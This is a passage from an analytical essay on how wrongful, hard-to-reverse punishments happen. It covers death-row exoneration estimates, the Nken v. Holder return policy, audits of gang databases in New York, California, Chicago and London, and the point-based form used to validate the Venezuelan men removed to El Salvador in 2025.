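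The method assumes that prisoners who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay, which is doubtful. Courts and governors tend to spare people whose guilt seems uncertain, so they probably execute fewer innocent people. When Gross and colleagues assumed that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, and that resentenced prisoners would have been exonerated at twice the average rate, the estimate was 4.4 percent.

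Exoneration is also an imperfect sign of innocence. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall from 4.1 to 3.7 percent. But some innocent prisoners are never exonerated, and Gross and colleagues think this error is larger, so they call their estimate conservative. An error rate of 4.1 percent corresponds to a precision of about 96 percent. They warn against applying the estimate to other crimes, and it is an even weaker guide to the precision of a gang database.

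Exonerations came an average of 10.1 years after conviction, with a range of 1 to 33 years. Some of that delay was due to slow courts rather than late evidence, but a state that carried out every death sentence within a few years would still have killed many of these people before anyone cleared them. Gross and colleagues think it is almost certain that several of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 were innocent.

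The study also supports Friedman's point about prison. Once prisoners no longer faced execution, they were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate on death row, although they were probably more likely to be innocent than those still there. Their punishment had become easier to reverse, but people had stopped checking whether it was right. This is a good reason not to treat imprisonment as reversible merely because the law allows release. It is a weaker argument for execution, which removes even the small chance of correction that a life prisoner has.

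### When the law assumes that people can come back

American courts also consider reversibility when deciding whether to grant a stay, an order that suspends a deportation during an appeal. Brooks (2023) argues that courts making preliminary decisions should weigh the option value of each choice as well as the merits, because they can reconsider later. A stay has high option value if removal is hard to undo, and low option value if someone who wins the appeal can return easily.

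The Supreme Court took the second view in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, had applied for asylum, saying that the Cameroonian government had persecuted him for taking part in protests. An immigration judge did not believe him. He later tried to reopen the case, arguing that conditions in Cameroon had changed, and asked for a stay of removal in the meantime. The U.S. government argued that he needed clear and convincing evidence that his removal was unlawful.

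According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Court rejected that demanding standard. It told judges to consider whether the appeal is likely to succeed, whether the applicant will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, how other parties would be harmed, and where the public interest lies. But it held that removal is "not categorically irreparable". Until 1996, leaving the country ended a person's appeal, so the law usually delayed removal automatically. Congress then allowed appeals to continue from abroad. Citing the government's brief, the Court added that people who won could get effective relief because they would be helped to return and regain their former immigration status.

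The brief had said that the government provided such help "by policy and practice". Three years later the Office of the Solicitor General (2012), which represents the government before the Court, wrote to correct that statement. The claim had rested on emails between agencies, which described officials handling cases one by one without an established procedure. Whether officials let someone back in could depend on the kind of ruling the person had won and on whether further proceedings required the person to be present. People who returned had to pay for their own travel and might go straight back into detention. Some who won their cases had faced "significant impediments" to returning, and the government was no longer confident that its process had been as consistently effective as the brief implied.

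The letter maintained that the Court was right in principle and announced a new directive from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Except in extraordinary circumstances, ICE would help a person return if the ruling on their appeal restored their permanent residence or if further removal proceedings required their presence. The directive leaves out people who win their appeals but meet neither condition. A report from NYU School of Law says the Justice Department knew as late as 2013 that immigrants were struggling to return after winning their appeals.

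The National Immigrant Justice Center's *Nken v. Holder* says that the centre and its allies asked the Court in May 2012 to remove the references to the return policy from its opinion. The passage has continued to influence stay decisions. In a Sixth Circuit ruling published on FindLaw, the judges quoted the passage when they found that a man named Sarkisov had not shown irreparable harm because he had only asserted that removal would cause such harm.

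Under *Nken*, a person can still prove a more specific harm than removal itself. This matters most to asylum seekers, because a flight back is no remedy for someone the other government has imprisoned or killed. Return can also depend on a foreign government's cooperation, as it did for the men the United States sent to a prison in El Salvador in 2025. To judge whether removal is reversible, a court needs to know how many successful appellants returned, how long it took and what had happened to them by then. The government's brief cited no source for its claim. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, complained that the parties had supplied no data on how many stays courts grant or how often their recipients later win.

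### Preventing mistakes and fixing them

Ordinary people also seem to worry more about wrongful punishments after they have happened. In *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, Rude and Shaddy (2024) ran six experiments in which 3,484 US adults considered a policy that would make, or had made, two kinds of mistake, such as punishing ten people who did not deserve it and missing ten who did. Participants could prevent or fix only one kind.

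| Policy | Share choosing to prevent missed offenders | Share choosing to fix missed offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified punishment | 60% | 29% |
| Penalties for poor work, unsafe driving or wasting water | 53% | 13% |
| Affirmative action, described as a punishment | 25% | 14% |
| Docked pay for poor work | 50% | 9% |
| Fines for increased water use | 55% | 14% |

The remaining participants chose the wrongly punished. The sixth experiment dealt only with rewards, for which the pattern ran the other way.

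When asked in advance, participants were mostly split about evenly, and in the affirmative action case three-quarters wanted to protect the innocent, so these results don't show that people want harsh rules. Preferences were clearer afterwards, when between 71 and 91 percent chose to fix the wrongful punishments. Rude and Shaddy suggest that innocent victims become easier to picture once the harm has happened, although vividness accounted for only about 5 percent of the effect on punishments in the one experiment that measured it.

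An employer can pay back a mistaken $500 deduction if people become concerned about it afterward, but no one can reverse an execution. A government that sets its threshold by asking the public beforehand could therefore adopt a rule that many of the same people would condemn once they saw the results. The pattern also appeared in a supplementary experiment in which each participant answered both questions.

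That inference goes beyond the data, because Rude and Shaddy did not vary how severe or reversible the punishments were. People might be more cautious from the start if they knew a mistake was permanent. Researchers could test this fairly easily by telling some participants that the punishment could not be undone. Meanwhile, anyone setting a threshold for an irreversible sanction could ask both questions at the design stage, including what they would think of the rule if it had already punished an innocent person.

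### When waiting also does irreversible harm

Laudan's concern for future victims also applies to waiting, since no later hearing can undo a killing by a released murderer. Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) make this point about the death penalty in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, arguing that if executions deter murders, refusing to execute trades some lives for others. The risk of an irreversible error cannot settle the matter, because murder also kills innocent people and cannot be undone.

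Their argument depends on executions deterring murders that the alternative, usually a long prison term, would not. Prison already keeps the offender away from most potential victims and leaves the case open to correction. Delay may also weaken deterrence. According to a Hoover Institution essay defending capital punishment, appeals provide enormous protection against wrongful execution, but lengthy ones can only lower the deterrent effect. If so, the lost deterrence must be weighed against the benefits of the hearing, and a large enough loss would make waiting the wrong choice.

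Waiting for a hearing is more dangerous when the suspect is free. In the earlier case, the probability of guilt is 0.95, the sanction is irreversible, and a perfect hearing adds a loss of 0.1. If the harm a guilty person does while free counts as a loss of 1, waiting is better than punishing at once unless more than 42 percent of the guilty do that harm before the hearing. If the loss is 10, because the likely harm is a death, the limit falls to about 4 percent. Irreversible harm to victims can therefore justify punishing at once, provided that the danger is that high and the authority cannot safely hold the person.

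Detention is the usual way to hold someone safely, but nobody can give back the time it takes. Suppose waiting in jail does 2 units of harm to an innocent person, a fifth of the harm of the final sanction. At a 0.95 probability of guilt, detention raises the expected harm by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, to 0.2. Waiting is still much better than punishing at once. Waiting stops being better when detention does 80 percent as much harm as the sanction, which is unlikely for an execution but quite possible for a short prison sentence.

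The balance changes when most of the people flagged are innocent. With the same figures, and a harm of 1 for releasing a guilty person, the official should release anyone whose probability of guilt is below 0.70. In the gang screening described earlier, where precision was 16 percent, detaining everyone flagged until their hearings would jail about five innocent people for each gang member held. An authority with evidence that weak should investigate people without detaining them, or leave them alone.

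## Gang databases and the reuse of weakly supported labels

Police gang databases are meant to support investigations, not punishment. Officers record that someone appears to belong to a gang, and detectives consult the record to find out, for example, who might retaliate after a shooting. A wrong label does limited harm during an investigation because a detective can check it and discard it. It can do far more harm when a court, an employer or an immigration agency receives it and treats it as fact.

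In most gang databases, officers classify people by deciding whether they meet written criteria, and the software stores the officers' decisions.

### How a name enters the New York database

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) describes an entry in its gang database as "simply an investigative lead" and forbids officers to stop or arrest anyone based on an entry alone. Its current rules, in *Criminal Group Database* (2026), allow a person to be entered if they admit gang membership to an officer or on their own social media account. A person can also be entered if an investigation gives officers a reasonable belief that they are a member and two independent and reliable sources identify them as one.

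Only intelligence, narcotics and gun violence units may nominate people. The nominating officer writes a narrative and attaches documents, and a supervisor reviews them. A social media analysis team and its supervisor then approve the entry, reject it or ask for more work. The rules require officers to tell the parents of anyone under 18 within 60 days, unless that would interfere with an investigation. They do not require officers to tell adults who are added.

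An entry has no fixed expiry date, but officers must review it every three years, or every two for a minor. They must remove the person unless he or she has been arrested for a violent, weapons or gang-related crime, is on probation or parole, or is in custody. These conditions are a better measure of trouble with the law than of gang membership. Someone who left a gang years ago stays on the list if they are on probation for shoplifting, while officers can remove an active member who avoids arrest.

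Until 2023 the NYPD also listed people who met any two of a looser set of criteria, which included spending time at a known gang location, associating with known members and a category called "other". A person can easily meet two of these criteria without belonging to a gang. Suppose one in ten young men on a housing estate is a member, and 90 percent of members but also 60 percent of the rest associate with known members, who are their neighbours and cousins. Association then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If presence at a gang location has the same ratio and is independent of association, the two together raise the odds of membership from 1:9 to 1:4. Four out of five young men who met both criteria would be false positives.

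The two-source rule should provide stronger evidence, but only if the sources are independent. In *Update on NYPD's Implementation of DOI's 2023 Criminal Group Database Recommendations*, the New York City Department of Investigation (2025) checked the paperwork for 531 people, 148 recently added and 383 due for review. A few officers had named themselves as one of the two sources. Other sources gave what looked like boilerplate, saying, for example, that they had learned from the precinct's field intelligence officer that the person was a known member. If both sources are repeating what the same colleague told them, the second adds no evidence. In January 2026 the NYPD (2026) accepted all 13 of the Department of Investigation's new recommendations, and its rules now exclude the nominating officer as a source and require substantive explanations.

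Old labels were a bigger problem. In September 2025 the NYPD found 3,846 entries that had never been queued for review when they were due. After reviewing them, it removed 3,478 and kept 368, so nine in ten no longer met the department's own standard for keeping them. Many of the people may once have been gang members, but an officer who looked them up before the removal would have seen a current label. The list shrank from 16,141 people in December 2022 to 8,563 in October 2025, partly because of such removals.

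Renewals also received less scrutiny than new entries. The Department of Investigation found that the same person signed as both the reporting officer and the reviewing supervisor. The NYPD has agreed to add a real second review, although the renewal rules it published in February 2026 still do not mention a supervisor.

### What the California auditors could measure

The best-known audit of a gang database is *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (California State Auditor, 2016). It tested whether agencies could back up their entries in CalGang, which police agencies across California share. CalGang then held records on more than 150,000 people. To add a gang member, an officer generally had to affirm at least two of ten criteria, though an admission during a jail housing interview was enough by itself. The system was supposed to delete a record after five years, but each newly recorded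 criterion restarted the five years.

The auditors took 25 people from each of four agencies and compared their 563 criteria entries with the supporting documents, such as arrest reports and officers' field notes. They found inadequate support for 131 entries, or 23 percent. Without those entries, the agencies had no adequate basis for listing 13 of the 100 people. This proportion is smaller because people had between five and six entries on average and needed only two to be listed. An unsupported surplus entry could still keep somebody in the system for another five years.

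| Criterion | Share of initial listings that used it | Entries reviewed | Entries without adequate support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted membership | 58% | 136 | 31 (23%) |
| Seen with documented members | 44% | 98 | 28 (29%) |
| Gang tattoos | 43% | 104 | 16 (15%) |
| Seen in gang areas | 30% | 63 | 6 (10%) |
| Gang dress | 25% | 33 | 7 (21%) |
| Jail housing interview | 24% | 35 | 3 (9%) |
| Arrested for a typical gang offence | 11% | 70 | 29 (41%) |
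| Named by a reliable informant | 6% | 11 | 8 (73%) |

Nearly a quarter of the recorded admissions had no adequate support, even though an admission sounds like the strongest of these criteria. Sonoma County listed one man partly because he had supposedly admitted gang membership during a jail interview. According to the interview record, he denied current membership and asked not to be housed with that gang. The only supported criterion was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented member had just left.

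The auditors could not find an arrest for nine of the 29 unsupported arrest entries. Most of the other entries cited arrests for common offences such as drug possession or violating probation. When the auditors questioned an arrest for possessing ammunition, Sonoma's administrator replied that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime", which assumes the gang membership that the arrest was supposed to support. Los Angeles defended an entry that cited a reliable informant by saying that the informant was the officer who made the decision.

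The audit cannot give the database's precision, because the auditors checked only whether the files contained what CalGang claimed they contained. Some of the 13 people may have been gang members whose paperwork was missing or who met other criteria that nobody had recorded. Some of the other 87 may not have been members, since the auditors accepted officers' written claims that a tattoo or a jacket was gang-related.

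A sample of 100 is also small. Even if it had been drawn at random from the whole database, 13 unsupported people would suggest a true share anywhere from about 7 to 21 percent. But each agency contributed 25 people whatever the size of its list, and the audit does not explain how the auditors chose them. Sonoma accounted for seven of the 13, Santa Ana for three, Los Angeles for two and Santa Clara for one. Without Sonoma, the share falls to 8 percent. Multiplying 13 percent by 150,000 would therefore give an estimate with no real basis. The sample is still enough to show that all four agencies had unsupported listings that their checks had missed.

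The audit's most quoted finding came from a separate electronic search of all the records, which found 42 people whose birth dates made them less than a year old when police entered them, 28 of them partly for "admitting to being gang members". These were presumably typing errors, and 42 is a tiny fraction of 150,000. A mistyped birth date doesn't clear someone of gang membership, but it does show that neither the software nor a supervisor stopped an impossible entry. Similar errors in deletion dates were more serious, leaving 257 people due to stay in CalGang for more than another century, one of them until the year 9997.

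### How a lead turns into evidence

The California State Auditor found at least four appeal rulings that cited CalGang as support for expert opinions or official conclusions about whether someone was a gang member. In another case, a jury had apparently received a CalGang printout. Three police agencies said they used the database for employment or military screening. CalGang's rules forbade using a listing as the basis for expert opinion in court or for job screening, and police officials told the auditors that a listing had little impact on anyone because the system only pointed to other documents. The auditors did not think these uses in court and screening were common, but they had searched only appeal rulings that mentioned the database by name, and most criminal cases never lead to an appeal ruling.

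The threshold formula shows why such reuse is dangerous even when the original listing was reasonable. Suppose a database has a precision of 80 percent, a figure chosen for illustration because nobody has measured the real one. If overlooking a gang link is four times as bad as wasting a detective's time on a wrong one, a lead is worth following at any probability above 20 percent, so the label is enough to justify investigating. But if wrongly jailing someone is 10 times as bad as wrongly leaving them free, as assumed earlier, the threshold for jail is 91 percent, which the label doesn't meet. On a list the size of New York's, 80 percent precision would mean about 1,700 false positives.

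A court could still use the label if it had enough other evidence. The odds at 80 percent are 4 to 1 and need to be 10 to 1, so further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 would be enough. That evidence has to be new, because if a prosecutor presents the label together with the field report that produced it, the court may count one observation twice. A judge who reads "gang member" on a form also cannot tell whether the label is based on a confession or on the person having worn a blue jacket.

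New York's system passes on labels in this stripped form. Ordinary officers cannot open the gang database, but when they look up a listed person in the NYPD's general search system, they see the listing and the gang's name. If the information is relevant to a criminal case, police also give it to the prosecutor, who must share it with the defence. The label can then reach a bail hearing, where decisions are quick and the defence has little time to investigate. The NYPD's rules bar it from giving the information to employers for background checks or to immigration authorities for deportation, but it may confirm a listing to other law enforcement agencies during joint gang investigations. It has little control over what those agencies do with the label later.

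Federal immigration agents arrested Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez at his Chicago home in 2017. At the time, the city's police records listed him as a gang member. He sued, and in a settlement that December the city acknowledged that it could not verify the label. By then he had spent more than eight months in detention. The label helped make him a target, though he was deportable regardless because he was in the country without permission.

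What happened to him could have happened to others. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2019 that police had labelled 134,242 people as gang members on arrest records over about two decades, and that 95 percent of them were Black or Latino. More than 500 outside agencies could see the information, and immigration agencies had searched it over 32,000 times in ten years. The inspector general also found that people had no way to learn of a label or appeal against it. Nobody, including the police, knows how many of these searches led to a deportation or affected any other decision, which is a good reason not to give 500 agencies access. The city's civilian police commission voted in 2023 to abolish the database.

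The Gangs Violence Matrix, which London's Metropolitan Police set up in 2012, gave each listed person a score and a rating of red, amber or green based on police records of violence and weapons. The score measured how dangerous someone seemed, not whether they belonged to a gang. A person could stay on the list with a score of zero, and Amnesty International reported in 2018 that about 40 percent of those listed had that score. An outside body that learned only that someone was "on the Matrix" could not tell a suspected gunman from a teenager with no recent record of violence.

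Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued an enforcement notice in November 2018. It found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, that police shared it too widely, and that some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had officially removed. In the borough of Newham, a council employee had emailed an unredacted list of 203 people to 44 recipients, and photographs of it later reached rival gang members. The regulator fined the council but could not say whether the leak had led to any particular attack. Deleting a name from the original list does not remove it from such copies, so a label can become irreversible once the list is shared.

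In response to a legal challenge, the Metropolitan Police conceded in 2022 that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully. It scrapped the Matrix in February 2024 and replaced it with an assessment of violence that does not depend on gang membership. The change removes one weak inference, but the new scores could be reused in the same way.

### The police case and the New York lawsuit

NYPD commissioner Jessica Tisch argues that the database saves lives. In testimony recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Defense of NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (2025), she told the city council that it helps detectives understand violence between crews and identify likely targets of retaliation after a shooting. She cited the indictment of 27 alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. A month earlier, she had credited the database with helping to indict 16 people over gang-related shootings, according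 to City & State's *Tisch touts NYPD gang database as NYC council considers shutting it down* (2025).

The claim is plausible, because retaliation can follow a shooting within hours and the database brings together information that would otherwise sit in separate files. The indictments show that detectives used the database in successful cases, but not that those cases would have failed without it or needed a list of thousands. Amsterdam News' *Calls grow for Mamdani to abolish the NYPD gang database* (2026) reports that police officials could not tell a 2024 council hearing how many shootings the database had prevented. That number is hard to produce for any police tool. But the list has nearly halved since 2022, so the NYPD could at least check how often people it removed later became suspects or victims in shootings.

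Evidence of harm is also incomplete. *Probe of NYPD gang database finds no evidence of harm* reports that the city's first review, in 2023, found no "evidence of harm" to listed people. Such harm is hard to find when people don't know they are listed. According to *Activists renew calls to end NYPD gang database, criticize city's review*, the same review found that the NYPD had refused about 98 percent of the Legal Aid Society's roughly 550 requests for information about the database.

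Three Black men are suing the city over harm they say the database has done to them. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), Devone Rice, Tyzjay Davis and Quamari McAllister deny ever belonging to a criminal group. Rice says officers arrested him for jaywalking in 2023 and held him for about five hours while gang detectives questioned him about other matters. Davis says police still call him a "known gang member" in their paperwork, although they moved him to an inactive list. Under the NYPD's rules, a past affiliation is permanently hidden once the person comes off the database, so either Davis's account or the NYPD's must be wrong or incomplete.

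McAllister, an emergency medical technician, says that during a traffic stop in 2017, officers learned of his listing, searched his pockets but not the driver's, and found a pocketknife. They held him for twelve hours on a weapons charge that was later dismissed. If his account is right, the label led to a search, which led to the kind of arrest that can now justify renewing a label. The NYPD's ban on relying on sealed arrests, with checks every six months, should prevent such an arrest from being used to renew the label once a court dismisses and seals the charge.

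In *Memorandum Decision and Order*, Cogan (2025), the federal judge hearing the case, allowed it to go ahead against the city. He had to assume at this stage that the men's factual claims were true, so the ruling of 29 December does not find the database unlawful. He doubted that McAllister's two stops were based on the listing, but thought the other two men had described enough repeated stops to seek an order against the city. He declined, pending more evidence, to let them represent everyone listed, and observed that people could be suffering similar harm without knowing the cause.

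The men also allege racial discrimination. About 99 percent of the people on the active list are Black or Hispanic, compared with roughly half of the city's population. That disparity alone does not give the false positive rate for any racial or ethnic group, which also depends on how many people in that group police listed who were not gang members. The complaint argues more specifically that the NYPD leaves out mostly white organisations such as the Proud Boys and Russian and Albanian crime groups. If so, members of those organisations face no risk from this label however strong the evidence against them, and better paperwork for individual entries would not correct the omission.

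A bill to abolish the database and forbid a successor went to the city council's public safety committee in January 2026 with 26 council members as sponsors, according to Intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 460* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani had backed abolition before taking office. In April 2026 he said the NYPD had made a number of reforms and that their results were part of an "active discussion". Campaigners took this as a sign that he might settle for keeping the database.

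## A point score that led to removal without a hearing

When someone is labeled a gang member, a judge or an immigration official usually still has to decide what to do about it. In March 2025 the US government skipped that decision for a group of Venezuelan men. It told officers to score suspected gang members on a paper form, the Alien Enemy Validation Guide, and 8 points were normally enough to remove someone from the country. The form is a checklist with points for each kind of evidence, and it uses no AI or statistical model.

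The legal basis was the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. On 14 March President Trump signed a proclamation declaring that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States. It made the gang's Venezuelan members removable under the Act if they were 14 or older and neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Vladeck, a legal scholar who writes a newsletter on the Supreme Court, argues that the Act exists for nationals of a country at war with the United States, such as Germans, Italians and Japanese during the Second World War. Officials can usually establish nationality from documents. Gangs don't issue identity documents, so the government needed another way to decide who was a member.

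### How officers scored people

The form is attached to the Attorney General's memo *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025), dated the same day as the proclamation. An officer ticked boxes for age, immigration status and nationality, then added up points for gang membership.

| Category | Evidence and points |
|---|---|
| Court outcomes and official documents | Conviction or penalty under a law against the gang's activity (10); court records identifying the person as a member (5) |
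| Self-admission | Telling an officer, even unwittingly, of being a member or associate (10) |
| Criminal conduct and information | Crime with other members (6); police or intelligence report of membership (4); credible witness or informant (3); detailed press report (2); doing business with the gang (2) |
| Documents and communications | Phone calls with known members about gang business (10); messages with known members, or several members' details in a phone (6); gang rules or membership papers (6); suspect financial transactions (3) |
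| Symbolism | Gang tattoos (4); gang insignia or dress (4); social media posts showing gang symbols or activity with members (2); graffiti (2); hand signs (2) |
| Association | Often seen with known members (2); group photos with two or more of them (2); living with known members (2) |

If a person scored 8 points or more, the officer was to "validate" them as a member. At 6 or 7, the officer could do so after consulting a supervisor and ICE's lawyers. At 5 or fewer, the officer was not to validate the person "at this time" and was to start ordinary removal proceedings where available.

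Two comments on the form qualified these cut-offs. If every point came from symbolism or association, the officer had to consult a supervisor and ICE's lawyers even at 8 points or more. At least one scoring category also had to involve conduct that occurred, or information that officials received, within the past five years. That condition is easy to meet, since a tip received last month about a friendship in 2010 would satisfy it, and the other points could come from conduct or information of any age.

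A supervisor then reviewed and signed the form and issued a warrant. Supervisors could ask for more information or an interview but did not have to. The officer served the person with a notice that they were "not entitled to a hearing, appeal, or judicial review". Under the memo, they were also ineligible for any other relief or protection from removal, even if they feared persecution in Venezuela. Officers who came across a suspect unexpectedly could make the arrest on a reasonable belief and fill in the form afterwards.

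Some of the point values are hard to explain. Court records that identify someone as a member and describe specific gang activity are worth 5 points, while text messages with a known member are worth 6. Five points alone are too few even for a discretionary validation. A person who admits to being an "associate" of the gang gets 10 points and is classified as a member on the form, although the proclamation applied only to members.

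### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose an officer thinks that a man's tattoo shows loyalty to the gang (4 points) and that his clothes do too (4 points). The man then has 8 points, all from symbolism, so the officer must consult a supervisor and a lawyer. One of them might point out that many young men in Caracas dress like that. The consultation is a limited safeguard, because the officer may still validate the man as a gang member afterwards without further evidence.

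Now suppose the man has the same tattoo (4 points) and a police report describes him as a member (4 points). He again has 8 points, but the officer need not consult a lawyer, because the report falls under criminal conduct and information. The form does not require an explanation of how the report's author knew. If a detective wrote the report after seeing the tattoo, all 8 points come from the tattoo, and the man has lost the lawyer's check that he would have had if the other 4 points had come from his shirt. Inspectors found the same fault in New York's gang database.

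Adding points makes sense only when the pieces of evidence are independent, so that their likelihood ratios multiply. Adding points is then equivalent to multiplying the ratios, provided each point multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. In the earlier gang screening, with a cost ratio of 10, the evidence needed a likelihood ratio of 990. For 8 points to represent that ratio, each point must multiply the odds by about 2.4, and each 4-point item by about 31.

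A tattoo would therefore have to be 31 times as common among members as among other people. If the police report is independent and equally strong, the two items give a 91 percent probability of membership. If the report only repeats the tattoo evidence, the combined likelihood ratio is still 31 and the probability is 24 percent. The form shows 8 points in both cases.

Choosing a better pool of suspects would help, but not enough. If one in five of the people scored were members, the two items would need a combined ratio of only 40, or about 6.3 each, to reach the threshold. But if the two items were one tattoo counted twice, the probability of membership would be 61 percent, still well below the threshold.

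These figures also assume that tattoos are fairly good evidence, which is doubtful. Law enforcement sources in the United States, Colombia, Chile and Venezuela told The Texas Tribune and ProPublica that tattoos do not indicate membership of Tren de Aragua. If they are right, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a tattoo and a report based on it barely change the probability that a man is a member.

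American border agents had taken a middle view in a Border Patrol bulletin of October 2023, which *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (Sarabia Roman, 2025) includes as an exhibit in the court case over the removals. The bulletin listed tattoos of AK-47s, trains and stars on the shoulders as possible signs of the gang, but described clocks, roses and Chicago Bulls clothing as typical of Venezuelan culture and not definite indicators. The Validation Guide contains no such list and leaves officers to decide which tattoos count. According to court filings and other documents that the Tribune and ProPublica obtained, the government relied partly on tattoos of crowns, clocks and the basketball player Michael Jordan's "Jumpman" logo.

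The association items overlap even more. A man who shares a flat with two brothers, both known members, could get 2 points each for living with members, often being seen with them, appearing in group photos with them and posting those photos online. All 8 points stem from having two flatmates. Because they all count as symbolism and association, a lawyer would have to look at the case. But if he has also sent the brothers a text message about anything at all, a literal reading of the form gives him another 6 points, and the officer then needs only the supervisor's signature. The form doesn't define a "known member" either, so if officers wrongly validated one brother, that error may add points to his flatmates' scores.

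No item subtracted points. A proper tally of evidence would subtract points for facts such as a clean record or years of steady work, which are presumably more common among non-members than members. A supervisor could consider such facts, including the person's own statements, but they did not change the score.

The memo cites no test of the form and no error rate for any item or cut-off. Setting the points properly would have required counting how often each item appeared among confirmed members and among comparable non-members. Confirmed members of a secretive gang may be hard to find, but officials could have scored a few hundred Venezuelan migrants whom nobody suspected and seen how many reached 8 points. That would have given a rough false positive rate in a few weeks. Without such data, the points reflect only how suspicious each item seemed to whoever wrote the form, and nobody can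 say whether 8 points mean a 95 percent chance of membership or a 20 percent chance.

### The burden on each side

A high score led to removal with no appeal, but a low score did not clear the person. According to a footnote on the form, a total of 5 points or less "is not a finding that an alien is not an Alien Enemy", and officers could revisit the decision at any time if they received more information.

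It is reasonable to reopen a case when new evidence appears, but only the government could do so. Suppose each scoring wrongly validates 5 percent of non-members. If officers score the same people five times, each time on unrelated information, about 23 percent of the non-members will reach 8 points at least once. Real scorings would reuse much of the same information, so the increase would be smaller, but an institution that can retry only its negative results will still produce more false positives than it would by using the form once.

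The memo set no standard of proof for membership beyond the points. The person accused had no chance to contest the points and, once removed, needed permission from the Secretary of Homeland Security to return.

This arrangement is the opposite of the one the option-value argument supports. A missed member could still face ordinary removal proceedings, and the memo acknowledged that officers could already arrest many suspects under existing criminal and immigration law. A false negative therefore mainly meant a slower removal, plus the risk that a real member would win the right to stay, while a false positive meant imprisonment abroad with no fixed end. If a false positive is 50 times as bad as a false negative, the threshold for removal without a hearing is a 98 percent probability of membership.

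Waiting would also have posed little danger, because the men flown out in March were already in detention. Longer detention would have harmed the innocent among them, but much less than what happened instead. If prosecutors wanted to build a criminal case against someone, the memo let officers hold him until the case was over, but officers had no equivalent instruction to hold someone while they checked whether he was a member.

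### The men sent to El Salvador

The Department of Homeland Security began interviewing Venezuelan detainees about gang membership in early March and moving them to a detention centre in Texas. According to *J.G.G. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), guards took the men from their cells early on 15 March, shackled them and loaded them onto planes. Nobody told them that the government had classified them as gang members or that they could challenge the classification. The proclamation became public that afternoon, and the planes left less than two hours later.

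The planes carried 252 Venezuelan men to El Salvador, where the authorities locked them in the Terrorism Confinement Center, a maximum-security prison. The government removed 137 of them solely under the Alien Enemies Act, and the Validation Guide mattered most for these men. The memo was a day old when the planes took off, so there was little time for careful scoring, though the interviews had started earlier.

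ProPublica and the Tribune, working with Venezuelan journalists, reviewed the cases of 238 men whose names CBS News had published. They also obtained the Department of Homeland Security's data on the men.

| What the department's data recorded | Men |
|---|---|
| US criminal conviction | 32 |
| Pending US charge, no conviction | 67 |
| Immigration violations only | 130 |

The data held only minimal details on nine men. Of the 32 with convictions, six had committed violent crimes. The reporters also searched foreign records and found arrests or convictions for 20 of the 238 men, and 11 of those cases involved violence. Chile had asked the United States to extradite one man to face kidnapping and drug charges.

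Neither the government data nor the reporters showed that Leonardo José Colmenares Solórzano, a youth football coach, had a criminal history. His sister said officials had detained him over his tattoos, which included a clock, an owl and a crown inspired by Real Madrid's badge. Wilker Gutiérrez Sierra was awaiting trial in Chicago for attempted murder and had pleaded not guilty. He may well have been dangerous, but his removal meant that no jury would decide whether he was guilty.

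Of the 238 men, 206, or 87 percent, had no US conviction. That does not show they were false positives, because the form was supposed to detect gang membership, and a gang member may never have been convicted of anything. A conviction for shoplifting also would not show that a man belonged to a gang. The conviction figures do undercut the administration's description of the men as "the worst of the worst".

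A false positive rate also requires the number of non-members whom officers scored, including those who got 5 points or fewer and stayed behind. The government has not given that number. Even precision would require establishing whether each man was a member. The 238 men also include many who were not among the 137 whom the government removed solely under the Act.

The most telling evidence may be that none of the 238 men appeared on lists the reporters obtained of about 1,400 alleged gang members, kept by Venezuelan law enforcement and Interpol. If all 238 were members and the lists covered a random 2 percent of the gang, the chance of finding no match would be under 1 percent. But the lists are not a random sample. They may favour senior figures who stayed in South America, and spelling differences can hide a match. The result therefore makes it less likely that every man was a member,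 but it doesn't show how many were not.

The administration stands by its classification and said it had vetted the men thoroughly, considering crimes outside the United States as well as inside. Tricia McLaughlin, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said the men recorded as non-criminals were terrorists, gang members and human rights abusers who "just don't have a rap sheet in the U.S." She said the department was confident in its assessments but would not provide further information to support them.

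McLaughlin is right that a clean American record does not clear anyone. Intelligence reports might also contain evidence that officials can't publish. But confidence in the assessments doesn't make them accurate. A hearing would have let a judge see at least some of the evidence before the planes left. Even if the assessments were 90 percent precise, about 14 of the 137 men would have gone to prison by mistake.

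The men spent four months there. On 18 July El Salvador released all 252 to Venezuela, in an exchange between governments that also freed ten Americans and eighty Venezuelan political prisoners. Their release did not depend on whether any of them belonged to the gang. The classification still bars them from entering the United States or receiving asylum there, and could lead to their assets being frozen.

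### What the courts required

A few detainees had managed to contact their lawyers the day before the flights. The lawyers guessed that their clients were about to be removed and filed suit at 1:12 a.m. on 15 March. Chief Judge James Boasberg barred the removal of the five named plaintiffs that morning. That evening, with the planes already in the air, he extended the order to everyone covered by the proclamation and told the government to keep custody of them. The government handed the men over in El Salvador anyway, and denies that it violated the order.

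On 7 April the Supreme Court set aside Boasberg's orders by five votes to four. It held that detainees must instead file petitions for habeas corpus, which require the government to justify a detention, in the district where they are held. Vladeck thinks this was wrong, but stresses that the Court also rejected removal without review. The Court required that detainees receive notice "in such a manner as will allow them to actually seek habeas relief", and all nine justices agreed that judicial review was available.

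Four days later the Attorney General replaced the memo. Officers now had to allow a reasonable time for a habeas petition, read the notice aloud in a language the person understood and leave a copy. The new notice no longer denied a right to judicial review and said the person could make a phone call, but it did not mention habeas corpus. The points, the cut-offs, both comments and the footnote on low scores stayed the same.

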